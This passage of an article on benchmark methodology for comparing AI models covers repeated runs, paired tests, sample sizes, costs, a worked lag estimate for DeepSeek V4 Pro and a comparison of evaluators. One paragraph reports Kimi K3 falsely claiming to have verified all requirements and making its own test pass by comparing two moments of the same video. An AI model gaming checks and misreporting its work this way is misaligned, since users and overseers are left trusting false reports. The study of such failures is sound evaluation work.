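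6. Run everything more than once. Official entries to the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard need five attempts at each task and must keep the standard time and hardware limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). If single runs vary by 3 points, the average of five varies by 1.3.

7. Report the paired difference, with its margin of error. This means comparing the two models task by task. Two separate error bars usually overstate the uncertainty of the gap, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

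The fifth check takes judgement, because not every strange failure is caused by the set-up. Li and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's failures on Terminal-Bench 4 in the openJiuwen scaffold. In 35 of them, Kimi ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. On one task, it had to design a games console whose picture matched a reference exactly, and it got its own test to show no errors by comparing two different moments of the video. These failures should count in Kimi's score because the set-up worked and the model reached the wrong conclusion.

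### How many tasks are enough?

A paired test of pass-or-fail results uses only the tasks on which two runs disagree, because a task that both models solve or both fail doesn't help to show which is better. Liu and Han's runs in different scaffolds disagreed on about 14% of tasks, or only six out of 45. If all six favour the same side, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 1 in 32, just below the usual threshold of 1 in 20. With only five disagreements, all favouring one side, the probability is 1 in 16, which isn't significant.

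Liu and Han calculated how often such a test would detect a real difference between two scaffolds:

| Tasks | What one run of each can detect |
|---|---|
| 45 | A difference of 12.9 points about half the time, and no difference more than 62% of the time |
| Fewer than 55 | No difference, however large, four times in five |
| 445 | A difference of about 5 points four times in five |

Many popular tests are small. The ten public agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) have between 45 and 607 tasks.

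Detecting a gap between models takes even more tasks than detecting one between scaffolds. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, changing the model changed 26% of outcomes. At that rate, a rough version of the same calculation puts the smallest detectable gap at about 7 points with 445 tasks and about 18 points with the 63 tasks that Li and colleagues used from Terminal-Bench 4. Three of the four closed–open gaps they found in common scaffolds were smaller than 18 points. Those gaps may still be real, but a single run often couldn't have distinguished them from chance.

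Repeating the same 63 tasks averages out random variation between runs, but it can't show whether 63 other tasks would have given the same gap. If a test finds no significant gap, the margin of error shows how large a gap it could have missed.

### What it costs

Repeated testing is cheap for short tasks but gets expensive as tasks get longer. In Liu and Han's study, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at a hard bug fix cost about $0.40. At that price, running all 445 tasks three times in each of three scaffolds would cost about $1,600.

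On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 cost $20.28 per task in the PI scaffold, so one run of 63 tasks cost almost $1,300. At that price, three runs in each of four scaffolds would cost about $15,000 for one model. The scaffold can change the cost as much as the model does. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also scored lower. Testers are therefore most tempted to skip reruns on long, difficult tasks, where scaffold effects and random variation are both largest.

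Choosing the scaffold on a small set of tasks saves money. Running four scaffolds on 450 tasks takes 1,800 attempts per model, while trying all four on 50 tasks and running only the winner on the other 400 takes 600. Fifty tasks can't reliably separate scaffolds that are a few points apart, but picking the wrong one of those lowers the score by only a few points. The drawback is that the tester no longer learns how much the gap varies between scaffolds on the other 400 tasks.

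### From raw scores to a range

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are detailed enough for a complete worked example. CAISI groups nine benchmarks into five domains and weights the domains equally.

| | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| Software engineering | 59.0% | 69.5% |
| Natural sciences | 82.0% | 81.5% |
| Abstract reasoning | 46.0% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics | 96.3% | 93.7% |
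| Average | 63.1% | 70.7% |
| CAISI's scale | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 |

The calculation has five steps.

1. Find what a percentage point is worth. Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 percentage points on average and by 199 points on CAISI's scale, which also draws on older benchmarks, so one percentage point corresponds to roughly 26 scale points.

2. Check that the gap is real. The margin of error on the 199-point difference is √(28² + 27²), or 39 points, if the two errors are independent. V4 Pro is therefore clearly behind Opus 4.6, which came out 2.6 months earlier, and its lag must be longer than that.

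3. Find the closed model that V4 Pro matches. CAISI found that it performs like GPT-5, released 8.5 months earlier.

4. Add the statistical error. CAISI didn't publish a score for GPT-5, but suppose it is also 800 ± 28. The difference between the two models then has a margin of 40 points. At the 33 points a month that closed models gained between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, 40 points are worth 1.2 months. This gives a lag of 7.3 to 9.7 months.

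5. Add the biases that the margin of error leaves out. One percentage point on the weighted average is worth 26 / 33, or 0.8 months.

| Remaining bias | Effect on the measured lag | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold, budget or hosting suited V4 Pro less well than GPT-5 | Too long | 1.6 months, if this cost V4 Pro 5 extra points on each agent benchmark |
| V4 Pro gained more from leaked questions | Too short | 1.2 months, if this added 5 extra points on SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience |
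| Closed laboratories waited longer before release | Too short, as a measure of technical progress | Perhaps several months |
| CAISI did not train V4 Pro further | Too long, as a forecast of what attackers could build | Unknown |

The agent benchmarks make up two-fifths of the average, so losing 5 points on each lowers the average by 2 points, equivalent to 1.6 months. The three public benchmarks in the second row make up three-tenths, so the same loss on each is equivalent to 1.2 months.

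The second bias comes from the extra time DeepSeek had to collect public questions, on purpose or by accident, since V4 Pro is more than eight months newer than GPT-5. This bias affects any lag, because the trailing model is always newer than the model it matches.

Subtracting 1.6 months from the lower end and adding 1.2 to the upper end gives a lag of about 6 to 11 months. This range applies to CAISI's mix of tasks, run in a plain scaffold, with the lag measured between public releases. It excludes the last two biases in the table because they concern different questions. The 5-point allowances are assumptions, which a tester could replace with measurements by running a second scaffold or new versions of the public questions.

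The range is wide, but it excludes the 2.2 months that one analysis of the Artificial Analysis index gave for the same model. Unfair testing would have had to lower V4 Pro's overall average by about 8 percentage points to explain the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate. The two more likely differ because they are based on different tasks.

### How the main testers compare

None of the four organisations that measure these gaps most often passes every check.

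| Tester | Design | Strongest points | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | One common scaffold | Held-out tests, matched budgets, reproduced scores | The scaffold may suit some models better |
| AISI | One standard set-up | Repeated attempts, a larger-budget check, transcript reading | Outside hosts may lower open-weight scores |
| Epoch AI | Scores from many testers | Many models and benchmarks | Scaffolds and tuning differ between scores |
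| METR | A scaffold chosen for each model | Separate tuning tasks, six runs, checks for cheating | Some models may get more useful tuning than others |

CAISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones comes closest to being trustworthy, though outsiders can't confirm that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. Its biggest omission is a second scaffold. Running V4 Pro and GPT-5 in another scaffold on PortBench and a sample of the hacking tasks would show whether the 1.6-month allowance above is too large or too small. CAISI should also keep some of the same benchmarks in each report, since it dropped ARC-AGI-2 between its assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

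The two ends of UK AISI's 4-to-7-month lag come from different tasks, and neither includes a margin of error. AISI reports that the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap, and the narrowing is convincing only if the earlier tests used similar tasks and settings.

Epoch AI's index is useful for tracking many models over time, but of the four, it protects least against unequal testing. A second version limited to benchmarks that Epoch runs itself, consistently across models, would show how much the outside scores affect the results.

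METR has the best procedure for measuring maximum capability, but its results are hard to compare across models unless it also reports how much tuning each model received and how much that tuning raised its score. Combining CAISI's benchmarks with METR's tuning procedure would be better than using either alone.

### What official guidance asks for

Guidance on testing has so far focused on getting a sound result for one model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their safety evaluations, at least matching the elicitation a relevant misuser could manage. That is sensible for judging whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't make two developers' results comparable, because each can meet the standard with a different scaffold, budget and amount of tuning.

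In the US, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's response to the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, the draft first asks evaluators to define their objective, then to select benchmarks that meet it. This order would prevent some of the confusion between typical use and maximum capability. The response argues that the draft should also treat reliability as a separate objective, because an accurate model may still be unreliable.

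A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the margin of error. CAISI tested the document's statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better statistics help account for random variation, but they can't correct the error introduced when a scaffold loses one model's commands.

NAAIMES (2026) is the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from several countries. It excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. For scaffold design, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and an example protocol from METR. A tester who follows all this advice could still spend far more time tuning one model than the other.
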